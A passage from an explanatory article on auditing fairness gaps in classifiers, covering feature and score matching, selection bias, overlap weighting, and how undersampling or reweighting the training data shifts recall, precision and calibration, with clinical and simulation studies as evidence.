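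If a model had a recall of 0.75 and a false positive rate of 0.15 in every group, these prevalences alone would make its precision for income 0.84 for White people and 0.56 for Hispanic people. But the income results suggest that the groups differ in more than prevalence.

For each task, the researchers trained one model that excluded race and ethnicity, one that used them as a feature, and a separate model for each group.

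| | Income | Public insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of adding group membership | Small improvements | Better predictions for nearly all groups |
| Gaps in log loss after matching on features | Explained to a greater degree | Mostly remain |
| Groups for which the same score means a different chance, in the model without group membership | "Other" | Nearly all |

Income therefore looks closer to covariate shift. People with similar schooling, jobs and hours have fairly similar chances of earning over $50,000 in every group. As in the schooling example, a good model would have higher recall and a higher false positive rate in groups with more high earners. A gap in these rates that remained after class balancing would be weak evidence that the model works badly for one of the groups.

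In the public insurance task, people with the same recorded features have different chances of coverage depending on their group, probably because the features omit something relevant. This could be household income, which affects eligibility for Medicaid. Neither class balancing nor matching on features can be relied on to remove the gaps between groups, even for the best possible model that doesn't use group membership.

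Matching on the score helped reveal that the income model's scores had a different meaning for the "Other" group than for the rest of the population. Adding race and ethnicity as a feature did not correct this, but training a separate model for the group did. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the group's small size may be the reason. It makes up less than 1% of the income data, so a shared model can fit it poorly with little effect on overall performance.

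A gap between groups can be unfair even when differences in occupation explain it. If employers steer members of one group into badly paid occupations, matching on occupation removes the effect of that steering from the comparison. The result would show that the model treats people in the same occupation alike, but it would not justify using predicted income to decide who gets a loan.

The published intervals also somewhat understate the uncertainty. The researchers resampled the test data 10,000 times but treated each person's weight as fixed, which leaves out the error in estimating the weights. They also did not apply the survey's own weights, which correct for some people being more likely than others to be sampled, so the results may not represent California as a whole.

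### Bad models that pass

T can be zero for a very bad model. Suppose the model in the schooling example flagged only people with little schooling, who are the least likely to have high incomes. Its recall in B would be 0.15 and its precision 0.10, the same as in the population weighted on schooling, so matching on features would explain every gap.

More realistically, a model might be trained on too few people with little schooling and predict badly for them. B's results would then be worse because it has more such people. But the model makes the same errors for such people in A, so T is again zero and the audit attributes B's worse results to schooling. Pfohl and colleagues warn that their method can't distinguish errors caused by a poor fit from errors that even the best model would make.

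Matching on the score has a similar weakness. A model could rank people in A accurately but give everyone in B a score of 0.05, the share of B that is positive. If 5% of the people in A with that score are also positive, the score means the same in both groups and the model passes, even though it cannot distinguish positives from negatives in B.

One safeguard is to train a separate model for each group, as in the census experiments. If a model trained only on group B predicts much better for B than the shared model does, the shared model could be improved, whatever T shows.

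Matching on features also stops being useful when the features predict the group almost perfectly, as X-rays can predict race when given to a neural network. P(group a | features) is then close to one for members of the group and close to zero for everybody else. The weighted population therefore consists almost entirely of the group itself, so T will be near zero. An auditor should check how accurately the second classifier predicts group membership before treating a gap as explained.

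### When the test data leave people out

So far the test data have represented the people on whom the model will be used. Under selection bias, some people are more likely than others to be included in the test data. If inclusion depends only on the features and the group, the chance of being positive among included people with given features stays correct, and matching on features remains valid under covariate shift. If inclusion depends on the true class as well as the group, this no longer holds.

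Within-group undersampling is a selection of this second kind. In the audit done by hand, it kept one in four of A's negatives and one in 19 of B's. Suppose a score of 0.3 originally meant a 30% chance of being positive in both groups. After undersampling, 63% of people with that score are positive in A and 89% in B, so matching on the score would show a difference that the auditor created. Pooled undersampling keeps the same share of negatives in both groups, so the figure rises to 67% in each. An auditor who wants to match on features or scores should do so before balancing the classes within groups.

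Selection that happens before the auditor receives the data is harder to deal with. In one of the simulations by Pfohl and colleagues, the data include 80% of negatives from each group, but only 50% of positives from one group and 25% from the other. Among people whose true chance of being positive is 40%, only 29% of those included from the first group would be positive, and 17% of those from the second. A model trained on such data, with group membership as an input, would predict 29% and 17% for these people. If the test data went through the same selection, an audit would find the model's scores accurate for both groups, but in the full population the scores would be too low for both, especially the second.

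An auditor who has only the selected data cannot detect this error by weighting on features, class or score. If the auditor knows the inclusion rates, they can restore the population by dividing each person's weight by that person's inclusion rate. Otherwise they have to make an assumption about why people are missing and examine how much the result depends on it.

Missing demographic data can itself cause selection, because people without a recorded race or sex drop out of comparisons between groups. Gosciak, Balagopalan and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Delayed*, warn that recording this data late may confound healthcare audits. If sicker patients visit a clinic more often and so have their race recorded sooner, an early audit would contain too many positives, and the excess could differ between groups. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) adds that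 readers need a baseline for how much an audit's conclusions normally vary. Without one, they can't tell whether a changed recommendation comes from the missing labels.

The test data may also come from the wrong place. In *P2NIA*, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2025) took an income model trained on Californians and tested it in other states, measuring the gap between how often it predicts a high income for men and for women. They use the differences in this gap across states to show that an audit on the wrong population can misstate a model's bias.

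### Comparing groups only where they overlap

An auditor could instead weight a group to resemble the population, but the weights would be 1 / P(group a | V), which can become very large. If only one in 1,000 people with certain features belongs to the group, that person counts 1,000 times, and a single wrong label could decide the result. Weighting one group to resemble another has the same problem. Pfohl and colleagues weighted the population to resemble the group partly because those weights, P(group a | V), can never exceed one.

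Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, avoid extreme weights by comparing two populations only where they overlap. If p(v) and q(v) are the frequencies of V in the two populations, the shared distribution is

s(v) ∝ p(v) × q(v) / (p(v) + q(v))

Each person's weight depends on how common their features are in the first population (p) and in the second (q). Weights are proportional to q / (p + q) for members of the first population and p / (p + q) for members of the second. If some features are nine times as common in the first population, its members with those features get a weight of 0.1 each, and members of the second population with the same features get 0.9. People whose features occur in only one population get a weight of zero.

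The method was designed to find out why a model does worse in a new place than where it was trained. It divides the loss of accuracy into three parts: the loss from moving from the training population to the shared distribution, the loss from replacing one population's outcomes with the other's within that distribution, and the loss from moving from the shared distribution to the new population. Cai and colleagues tested it on employment predictions from census data, where they had created the differences themselves and so knew the right answer.

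| Training data | Test data | Loss from moving to shared features | Loss from different outcomes at the same features | Loss from moving to the new population's features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, education left out | Maryland | 0.8 points | 6.3 points | 1.4 points |
| Only people up to age 25 | All ages | 0.2 points | 0.0 points | 17.2 points |
| Too many people up to age 25 | All ages | 2.0 points | 0.3 points | 5.2 points |

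In the first row, people in Maryland were more educated than people in West Virginia, and education affects employment, so people with the same recorded features had different chances of having a job in the two states. When the researchers added education to the features and trained a new model on West Virginia, accuracy in Maryland rose from 61% to 70%. Adding the right feature might also shrink the gaps in the public insurance task.

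The second row shows an advantage over T. People over 25 have no counterparts in the training data, and nearly all of the loss appears in the part reserved for people without counterparts. If an auditor treated those over 25 as a group and matched on features, the weighted population would contain only that group. T would be zero, with no indication that the group had been compared with no one.

Pfohl and colleagues applied the overlap weights to their own simulations and got results that mostly agreed with those from T. However, the overlap method handles only two populations at a time. Its three-part division also requires a measure that averages over individuals, so it does not directly apply to F1.

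V can also be the true class. For Groups A and B, with prevalences of 20% and 5%, the shared distribution has a prevalence of 8.4%. At that prevalence, precision is 0.42 in both groups if their error rates are equal. With B's lower false positive rate, precision rises to 0.60 in B and stays at 0.42 in A.

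## Undersampling or reweighting the training data before the audit

Developers often balance the training data too, usually because a classifier trained on few positives flags hardly anyone. Unlike random undersampling of the test data, this changes recall and the false positive rate. It can also change the gaps between groups, even if the classifier still ranks people in the same order.

### How discarding negatives raises the scores

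Take all the people who share certain features, and let p be the share of them who are positive. Suppose a developer keeps every positive and a random fraction β of the negatives. For every p positives there used to be 1 − p negatives, and now there are β(1 − p). The share of positives among these people becomes

p_s = p / (p + β(1 − p))

Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi, in *When is undersampling effective in unbalanced classification tasks?*, derive this from Bayes' rule. The only assumption is that the chance of keeping a negative does not depend on its features. The formula is simpler in odds:

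p_s / (1 − p_s) = (1/β) × p / (1 − p)

Everyone's odds rise by the same factor, 1/β. With β = 0.1, they rise tenfold. A score of 0.5 then means odds of 1, so the original odds were 0.1 and the original probability was 0.1 / 1.1 = 0.09. A developer who leaves the threshold at 0.5 therefore flags everyone whose real chance of being positive is above 9%.

Lowering a threshold adds flags and removes none, so recall and the false positive rate both rise. Precision usually falls, because the newly flagged people have between a 9% and 50% chance of being positive, while those already flagged had a chance above 50%.

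In this invented example, the model predicts everyone's chances exactly, and each group has 1,000 people:

| Chance of being positive | Score after undersampling (β = 0.1) | People in Group A | People in Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.17 | 600 | 600 |
| 20% | 0.71 | 200 | 350 |
| 60% | 0.94 | 200 | 50 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the original model flags only people with a 60% chance. The model trained on undersampled data also flags those with a 20% chance.

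| Training data | Recall in A and B | False positive rate in A and B | Precision in A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All negatives | 0.70, 0.27 | 0.10, 0.02 | 0.60, 0.60 |
| One negative in ten | 0.93, 0.89 | 0.29, 0.34 | 0.40, 0.25 |

The recall gap shrinks from 0.43 to 0.04, the gap in false positive rates reverses, and a precision gap of 0.15 appears. The area under the ROC curve stays the same in each group because the ranking has not changed. The gaps changed because the groups have different numbers of people between the old threshold and the new one.

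If the developer balances the classes completely, β equals π / (1 − π), and a threshold of 0.5 acts like a threshold of π. At a prevalence of 5%, the model flags everyone with more than a 5% chance of being positive. By the cost formula in Long's discussion of detention, that threshold is right only if a missed positive is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* proves how to set the share of negatives in the training data according to how bad each error is. If a missed positive is nine times as bad as a false alarm, for example, the developer should keep one negative in nine. Balancing to equal numbers ties the threshold to the prevalence, regardless of how bad each error is.

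Balancing within each group changes the ranking if the model uses group membership. In the audit by hand, prevalence was 20% in Group A and 5% in Group B. Balancing each group's training data would multiply the predicted odds by four in A and by 19 in B, moving people in B up relative to people in A. A threshold of 0.5 would then act like 0.20 in A and 0.05 in B.

### Correcting the scores or moving the threshold

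Solving the formula for p gives the original probability:

p = βp_s / (βp_s + 1 − p_s)

With β = 0.1, a score of 0.8 becomes 0.29. The developer could also keep the scores and raise the threshold from 0.5 to 0.91, which restores the original decisions. In the example, people with a score of 0.71 would no longer be flagged. The simplest option is to train on all the data and lower the threshold to 0.09, which produces the same flags as undersampling.

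The correction assumes that the model has learned the probabilities in its training data. *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* (2024) found that the correction can produce poorly calibrated probabilities for some kinds of model, partly because a bias in decision trees makes the estimated prevalence depend on β. A common alternative is Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from scores to outcomes. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, show that Platt scaling can fail too. They consider it appropriate only if it would also have calibrated the same model trained on all the data.

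The formula also fails for SMOTE, a method that creates artificial positives by interpolating between real ones. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* explains that SMOTE changes the distribution of the positives' features as well as the number of positives. Recalibrating on held-out data still worked in that study's experiments.

With unlimited training data, undersampling would leave the ranking unchanged, because the formula preserves order. Discarding examples from a limited dataset makes the estimates noisier, which can put people in the wrong order. But undersampling also spreads out low probabilities. With β = 0.1, chances of 1% and 2% become 9% and 17%, so the same noise is less likely to swap them. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues show that undersampling improves the ranking of two similar cases when the extra spread outweighs the extra noise. In one simulation with 5% positives and 1,000 training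 examples, this condition held for 89% of the test cases. Among those cases, the rank correlation between estimated and true probabilities rose from 0.30 to 0.75. The researchers warn that the overall benefit is hard to predict, because it depends on the model's noise, on β and on the cases in the test data.

### Ovarian tumors and later replications

Clinical studies have mostly found no such improvement. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, predicted whether ovarian tumors were malignant in 3,369 premenopausal women, 20% of whom had a malignant tumor. The predictors were the woman's age, the tumor's diameter and the number of small projections inside it. They trained logistic regression models on data from 2,695 women, either unchanged or resampled by undersampling, random oversampling (duplicating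 positives) or SMOTE, and tested all the models on the other 674 women at the original prevalence.

| | Original data, threshold 0.5 | Balanced data, threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.79 to 0.80 | 0.79 to 0.80 |
| Recall | 29% to 31% | 69% to 75% |
| Specificity | 96% | 74% to 78% |
| Calibration intercept | 0.05 to 0.06 | −1.50 to −1.32 |

When the researchers lowered the original models' threshold to 0.192 (the share of malignant tumors in the training data), recall and specificity were in the same ranges as for the balanced models. The odds formula predicts this result for complete balancing. Recall rose, but the published rates imply that precision in the test data fell from about 0.67 to about 0.44.

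The calibration intercept is the amount to add to everyone's predicted log odds to make the predictions right on average, so a negative value means the model overestimates risk. The training data had 518 malignant and 2,177 benign tumors, so undersampling to equal class sizes kept a fraction β = 0.238 of the benign ones. The formula predicts an intercept of ln 0.238 = −1.44, and the measured value for standard logistic regression was −1.50, with a 95% interval from −1.72 to −1.28.

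These overestimates matter if doctors use the score to decide whom to refer to a specialist. After undersampling, a score of 0.30 corresponds to a real risk of about 9%. A doctor who wanted to refer women with a risk of at least 30% would refer many whose risk was much lower. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues calculated the net benefit of such referrals, which is the number of correct referrals minus the number of unnecessary ones, with the unnecessary ones weighted by their harm. For thresholds of 0.3 or more, the balanced models had a negative net benefit, so using them was worse than referring nobody.

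The team also simulated 24 scenarios with different prevalences, sample sizes and numbers of predictors, 2,000 times each. Models trained on balanced data never had a higher median area under the ROC curve than models trained on the original data. Undersampling often lowered it, especially with few positives and many predictors. At a prevalence of 1%, undersampling reduces a training set of 2,500 people to about 25 positives and 25 negatives. Adjusting the intercept on the original training data corrected the average overestimate in almost every scenario.

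Logistic regression is a simple method, so the result might not hold for others. Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, ran similar simulations with several machine-learning methods. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, report that in those simulations, models trained without correction were at least as well calibrated as corrected models, and recalibration could not fully repair the corrected ones.

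Andersen and colleagues then tested ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients, with outcomes such as diabetes, sepsis deaths and low blood sugar. They invited the developers of several published models to retrain them with only the class ratio changed. All test data kept the original ratio. Undersampling changed the area under the ROC curve by −0.004, which was not statistically significant, and oversampling and SMOTE lowered it slightly. Balancing raised the Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted probability and outcome, by between 0.029 and 0.080. For comparison, a model that predicts 5% for everyone at a prevalence of 5% has a Brier score of only 0.0475.

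*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* uses two kinds of tree-based model on five datasets to compare undersampling with class weights, which make positives count more in training. Calibration error here is the average difference between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.

| Training | Calibration error | Area under the ROC curve | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.052 | 0.850 | 0.530 |
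| Class weights | 0.058 | 0.861 | 0.533 |
| Undersampling | 0.186 | 0.839 | 0.555 |

A developer looking only at F1 would choose undersampling, which has by far the worst probability estimates. The study concludes that the harm comes from altering the training data, not from rebalancing the classes. This conclusion probably does not extend to logistic regression, where giving negatives a weight of β shifts the odds by the same factor as keeping a fraction β of them. In a fully grown decision tree, weighting has little effect because most leaves contain only one class.

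On the most imbalanced dataset, with only 34 positives, undersampling raised the calibration error from 0.008 to 0.395. The study attributes the increase to the tiny training set, because a balanced random sample of the same size did equally badly. But that sample was also half positive, so it had the same shift in odds, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of the shift from the effect of training set size.

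Some earlier evidence seemed to favor balancing the training data. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) describes work by Wallace and Dahabreh, who measured the Brier score separately for positives and negatives. They found that models trained on imbalanced data underestimate probabilities for the rare class even when overall calibration looks good. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues object that a better score among positives only means that the predictions for positives are closer to 1. Suppose a model has no useful information and gives everyone a score equal to the prevalence, 0.05. Its Brier score among positives is 0.90. Balancing the training data raises all its predictions to 0.5, which lowers the Brier score among positives to 0.25, a better score, even though the predictions are now ten times too high.

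### When undersampling is hard to beat

Research on worst-group performance, meaning accuracy in the group a model serves worst, is more favorable to undersampling. Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2023), in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, list results for four datasets that other researchers had used:

| Data | Undersampling: worst-group accuracy | Best other method |
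|---|---|---|
| CelebA (photographs of faces) | 85.6% | 86.9% |
| Waterbirds (photographs of birds) | 89.1% | 87.6% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | 68.9% | 78.0% |

On CelebA, undersampling discarded 97% of the training data and still came within the margin of error of the best method. On MultiNLI it was nine percentage points worse.

Chatterji and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. They consider training data with a large majority and a small minority, which may be two classes or two groups of people, and test data with equal numbers of both. Excess error is the amount by which a classifier's error rate exceeds the lowest possible rate. When the minority is a class, they prove that in the worst case every method has an excess error of at least

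1 / (600 × n_min^(1/3))

where n_min is the number of minority examples. The number of majority examples does not appear. To classify a case, a method has to know which class is more common among cases with those features, and unlimited data on one class cannot reveal how common the other is. A simple classifier trained on undersampled data has an excess error that shrinks at the same rate, so undersampling is "minimax optimal": apart from a constant factor, no method has a better guarantee in the worst case.

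The proof assumes a single feature whose distribution within each class changes gradually. It also concerns the hardest possible problem of this kind, and real data may have structure that a better method can use. The constant is so small that with 100 minority examples the minimum excess error is only 0.0004, so the theorem shows how fast errors shrink but not how large they are. A method that uses all the data can have the same guarantee, so the result does not show that discarding data is necessary.

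When the minority is a group of people, the proof assumes that people with the same features are equally likely to be positive in both groups. Undersampling is then optimal only if the groups' features hardly overlap. If they overlap a lot, undersampling discards useful information that people in the majority provide about similar people in the minority.

The theorem does not contradict the ovarian study. When the minority is a class, the theorem concerns balanced accuracy, which does not require realistic probabilities. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues reached a similar balance between recall and specificity by moving the classification threshold.

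Chatterji and colleagues also trained image classifiers on 2,500 photographs of cats and 500 of dogs, using weights to correct for the imbalance. Adding more dog photographs raised accuracy on a balanced test set by about six percentage points, while adding more of cats made little difference and sometimes lowered it.

### Weights that equalize prevalence between groups

Class weights and pooled undersampling ignore group membership. Kamiran and Calders proposed training weights that depend on both group and class:

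w = P(group) × P(class) / P(group and class)

The numerator is how common a combination of group and class would be if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is how common it actually is. Suppose 20% of 10,000 people belong to Group A, where prevalence is 13.5%, and the rest belong to Group B, where it is 10%. Overall prevalence is 10.7%.

| | People | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
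| A, positive | 270 | 0.107 / 0.135 = 0.793 | 214 |
| A, negative | 1,730 | 0.893 / 0.865 = 1.032 | 1,786 |
| B, positive | 800 | 0.107 / 0.100 = 1.070 | 856 |
| B, negative | 7,200 | 0.893 / 0.900 = 0.992 | 7,144 |

The weights leave the group sizes unchanged and positives rare, but give both groups a prevalence of 10.7%. If a logistic regression uses group membership, the weights multiply the odds by 0.793 / 1.032 = 0.77 in A and by 1.070 / 0.992 = 1.08 in B. A threshold of 0.5 then acts like a threshold of 0.57 in A and 0.48 in B. The model would no longer flag a person in A with a 52% chance of being positive, but would now flag a person in B with a 49% chance.

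The adjustment is larger in A because A is the smaller group, and overall prevalence is always closer to that of the larger group.

Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, measured the consequences in simulations with these group sizes and prevalences. In each of 3,000 runs, they generated 10,000 people with three features unrelated to group membership, trained models on 70% of them with and without the weights, and tested the models on the other 30%, unweighted, at a threshold of 0.5. The miss rate is one minus recall.

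| Logistic regression | Without weights | With weights |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate in A (20% of people) | 30.7% | 36.8% |
| Miss rate in B (80% of people) | 41.0% | 38.9% |
| Gap | 10.3 points | 2.1 points |
| Share of A flagged | 12.6% | 11.1% |
| Share of B flagged | 8.5% | 9.0% |

The gap in miss rates shrank by 8.2 percentage points, and 6.1 of those points (74%) came from more missed cases in A, or 82 more per 10,000 members of A. In a population of 10,000 with 270 positives in A and 800 in B, the model would miss about 16 more cases in A and about 17 fewer in B. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so a developer who checked only accuracy and the gap would think the weights had improved fairness without any downside.

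The weights raised the higher-prevalence group's miss rate by 3.6 points when group A was half the population, but by only 2.0 points when the higher-prevalence group was the majority. They could also help a smaller group, lowering its miss rate by 11.2 points when its prevalence was 7%.

Five other kinds of model gave similar results, with the miss rate in the small, higher-prevalence group rising by 3.9 to 6.2 points. For the decision tree, the weights also reduced parity, widening the gap between the groups' miss rates from almost zero to 4.3 points.

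Ionescu and colleagues stress that their simulated labels are correct. They note that recorded labels for postpartum depression may not be, because doctors are less likely to screen or treat women from racial and ethnic minorities. If records miss many of a group's cases, its prevalence looks low, and the weights raise its scores. If the true prevalence in A were 13.5% but the records showed only 7%, the weights would raise A's prevalence in the training data to 9.4%, which is closer to the truth. The same method can therefore harm a group or partly correct an injustice, depending on how complete the group's records are, and an auditor cannot tell which from the recorded labels alone.

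The models in these simulations could distinguish the groups only by the group variable. Many clinical models leave race out. In those models, features related to race would capture part of the difference between groups, and the effect of the weights would be harder to predict.

### Balancing outcomes or collecting more data

Instead of weighting the existing data, a developer could collect more from the smaller group. Zhioua, Binkyte and colleagues (2025) tested this on three standard datasets in *On the Origins of Sampling Bias*. With Dutch census data, for example, they trained models on 100 people from the privileged group and between 2 and 100 from the other. Adding people at random from the smaller group typically widened the gap between groups, and adding only those with the favorable outcome (the positive class) worked better.

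This is likely because a model can't learn from two people that their group has the favorable outcome less often. With 100 people, the model can learn this and lower the whole group's scores. Zhioua and colleagues found that very small or unbalanced training sets tend to make discrimination look smaller than it is. They compared recall, false positive rates and other measures, and found that the area under the ROC curve was less sensitive to this problem.

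Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, provide a theory for models that do not use group membership. Suppose a developer adds positives to the group with lower prevalence until both groups have the same prevalence. For a person with given features, the odds of being positive in the training data then rise by a factor of

1 + (OR − 1) × ω

where OR is the original ratio between the two groups' odds and ω is the share of positives with similar features who belong to the lower-prevalence group. In the audit by hand, the ratio was 4.75, and B would need 375 more positives in addition to its 100. Scores would rise 4.75-fold where all similar positives come from B, 2.9-fold where half do, and not at all where none do. B's recall therefore tends to rise more than A's, provided that many of B's positives were just below the threshold.

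Adding people from B without changing its prevalence raises scores only where people in B are more likely to be positive than people in A with the same features. Where they are less likely, it lowers scores, which can reduce B's recall. The theory matches the direction of Zhioua and colleagues' results, although the models they tested used group membership.

Ma and colleagues also study using artificial data to balance all four combinations of group and class. They prove that this narrows the recall gap under certain conditions, including that the artificial examples closely resemble real ones. But exact balance does not always give the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy, so their method tries different amounts of artificial data for each combination. It then selects the mix with the smallest recall gap on real validation data, subject to a limit on lost accuracy.

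Adding examples of an underrepresented group can make a model more accurate for that group even if the gap in recall between groups grows. Artificial examples are less certain to help. In *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction*, Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou (2026) predicted housing placements for 471 homeless people, with about four men for every woman. They used SMOTE to add artificial examples of women until there were about 70% as many women as men, but this did not consistently improve accuracy or fairness. They reserved 15% of the data for testing, so their audit included only about 70 people, perhaps 14 of them women, and could have missed a sizable improvement.

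### Why the test data need a different ratio

Undersampling the test data in the same way as the training data hides the distortion in the scores. In the example with β = 0.1, people with a 20% chance of being positive receive a score of 0.71. Group A has 40 positives and 160 negatives with that score. If the auditor keeps one negative in ten, 40 positives and 16 negatives remain, so 71% are positive and the score looks calibrated.

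Precision is misleading too:

| Data for testing the undersampled model | Precision in A | Precision in B |
|---|---|---|
| Natural prevalence | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| One negative in ten | 0.87 | 0.77 |

Three in four flags are wrong in B, but in the undersampled test data about three in four are right.

Applying Kamiran and Calders's weights to the test data can also hide a difference in how often a model flags each group. In the simulations by Ionescu and colleagues, the reweighted model flagged 11.1% of group A and 9.0% of group B. The published rates imply that if an auditor applied the same kind of weights to the test data, the model would seem to flag about 9.4% of each group. The auditor would report equal treatment because the weights had removed the difference in prevalence between the groups.

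Oversampling before splitting the data causes another error, overlap between the training and test data, which may have affected Li's recidivism study. Artificial people created by SMOTE can also cause this overlap. *Clinical, endoscopic, and pathological features of synchronous multiple early-stage colorectal cancer* compares applying SMOTE before and after the split, using data with 47 positives and 1,034 negatives. The area under the ROC curve was 0.783 with SMOTE before the split and 0.780 with SMOTE only on the training data, so the bias was small for that regression model.

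The developer should therefore set aside the test data first and resample only what remains. The data used to recalibrate the scores or choose the threshold should also have the natural prevalence and be separate from the test data. An auditor can still add results at a common prevalence afterwards by weighting the evaluation.

To find out whether resampling did more than move the threshold, the auditor can compare the new model with the original on the same test data, using corresponding thresholds. Under pooled undersampling with β = 0.1, a threshold of 0.5 for the new model corresponds to 0.09 for the original. If both models have the same recall and false positive rate in every group, the developer could have obtained the same decisions without discarding any training data.
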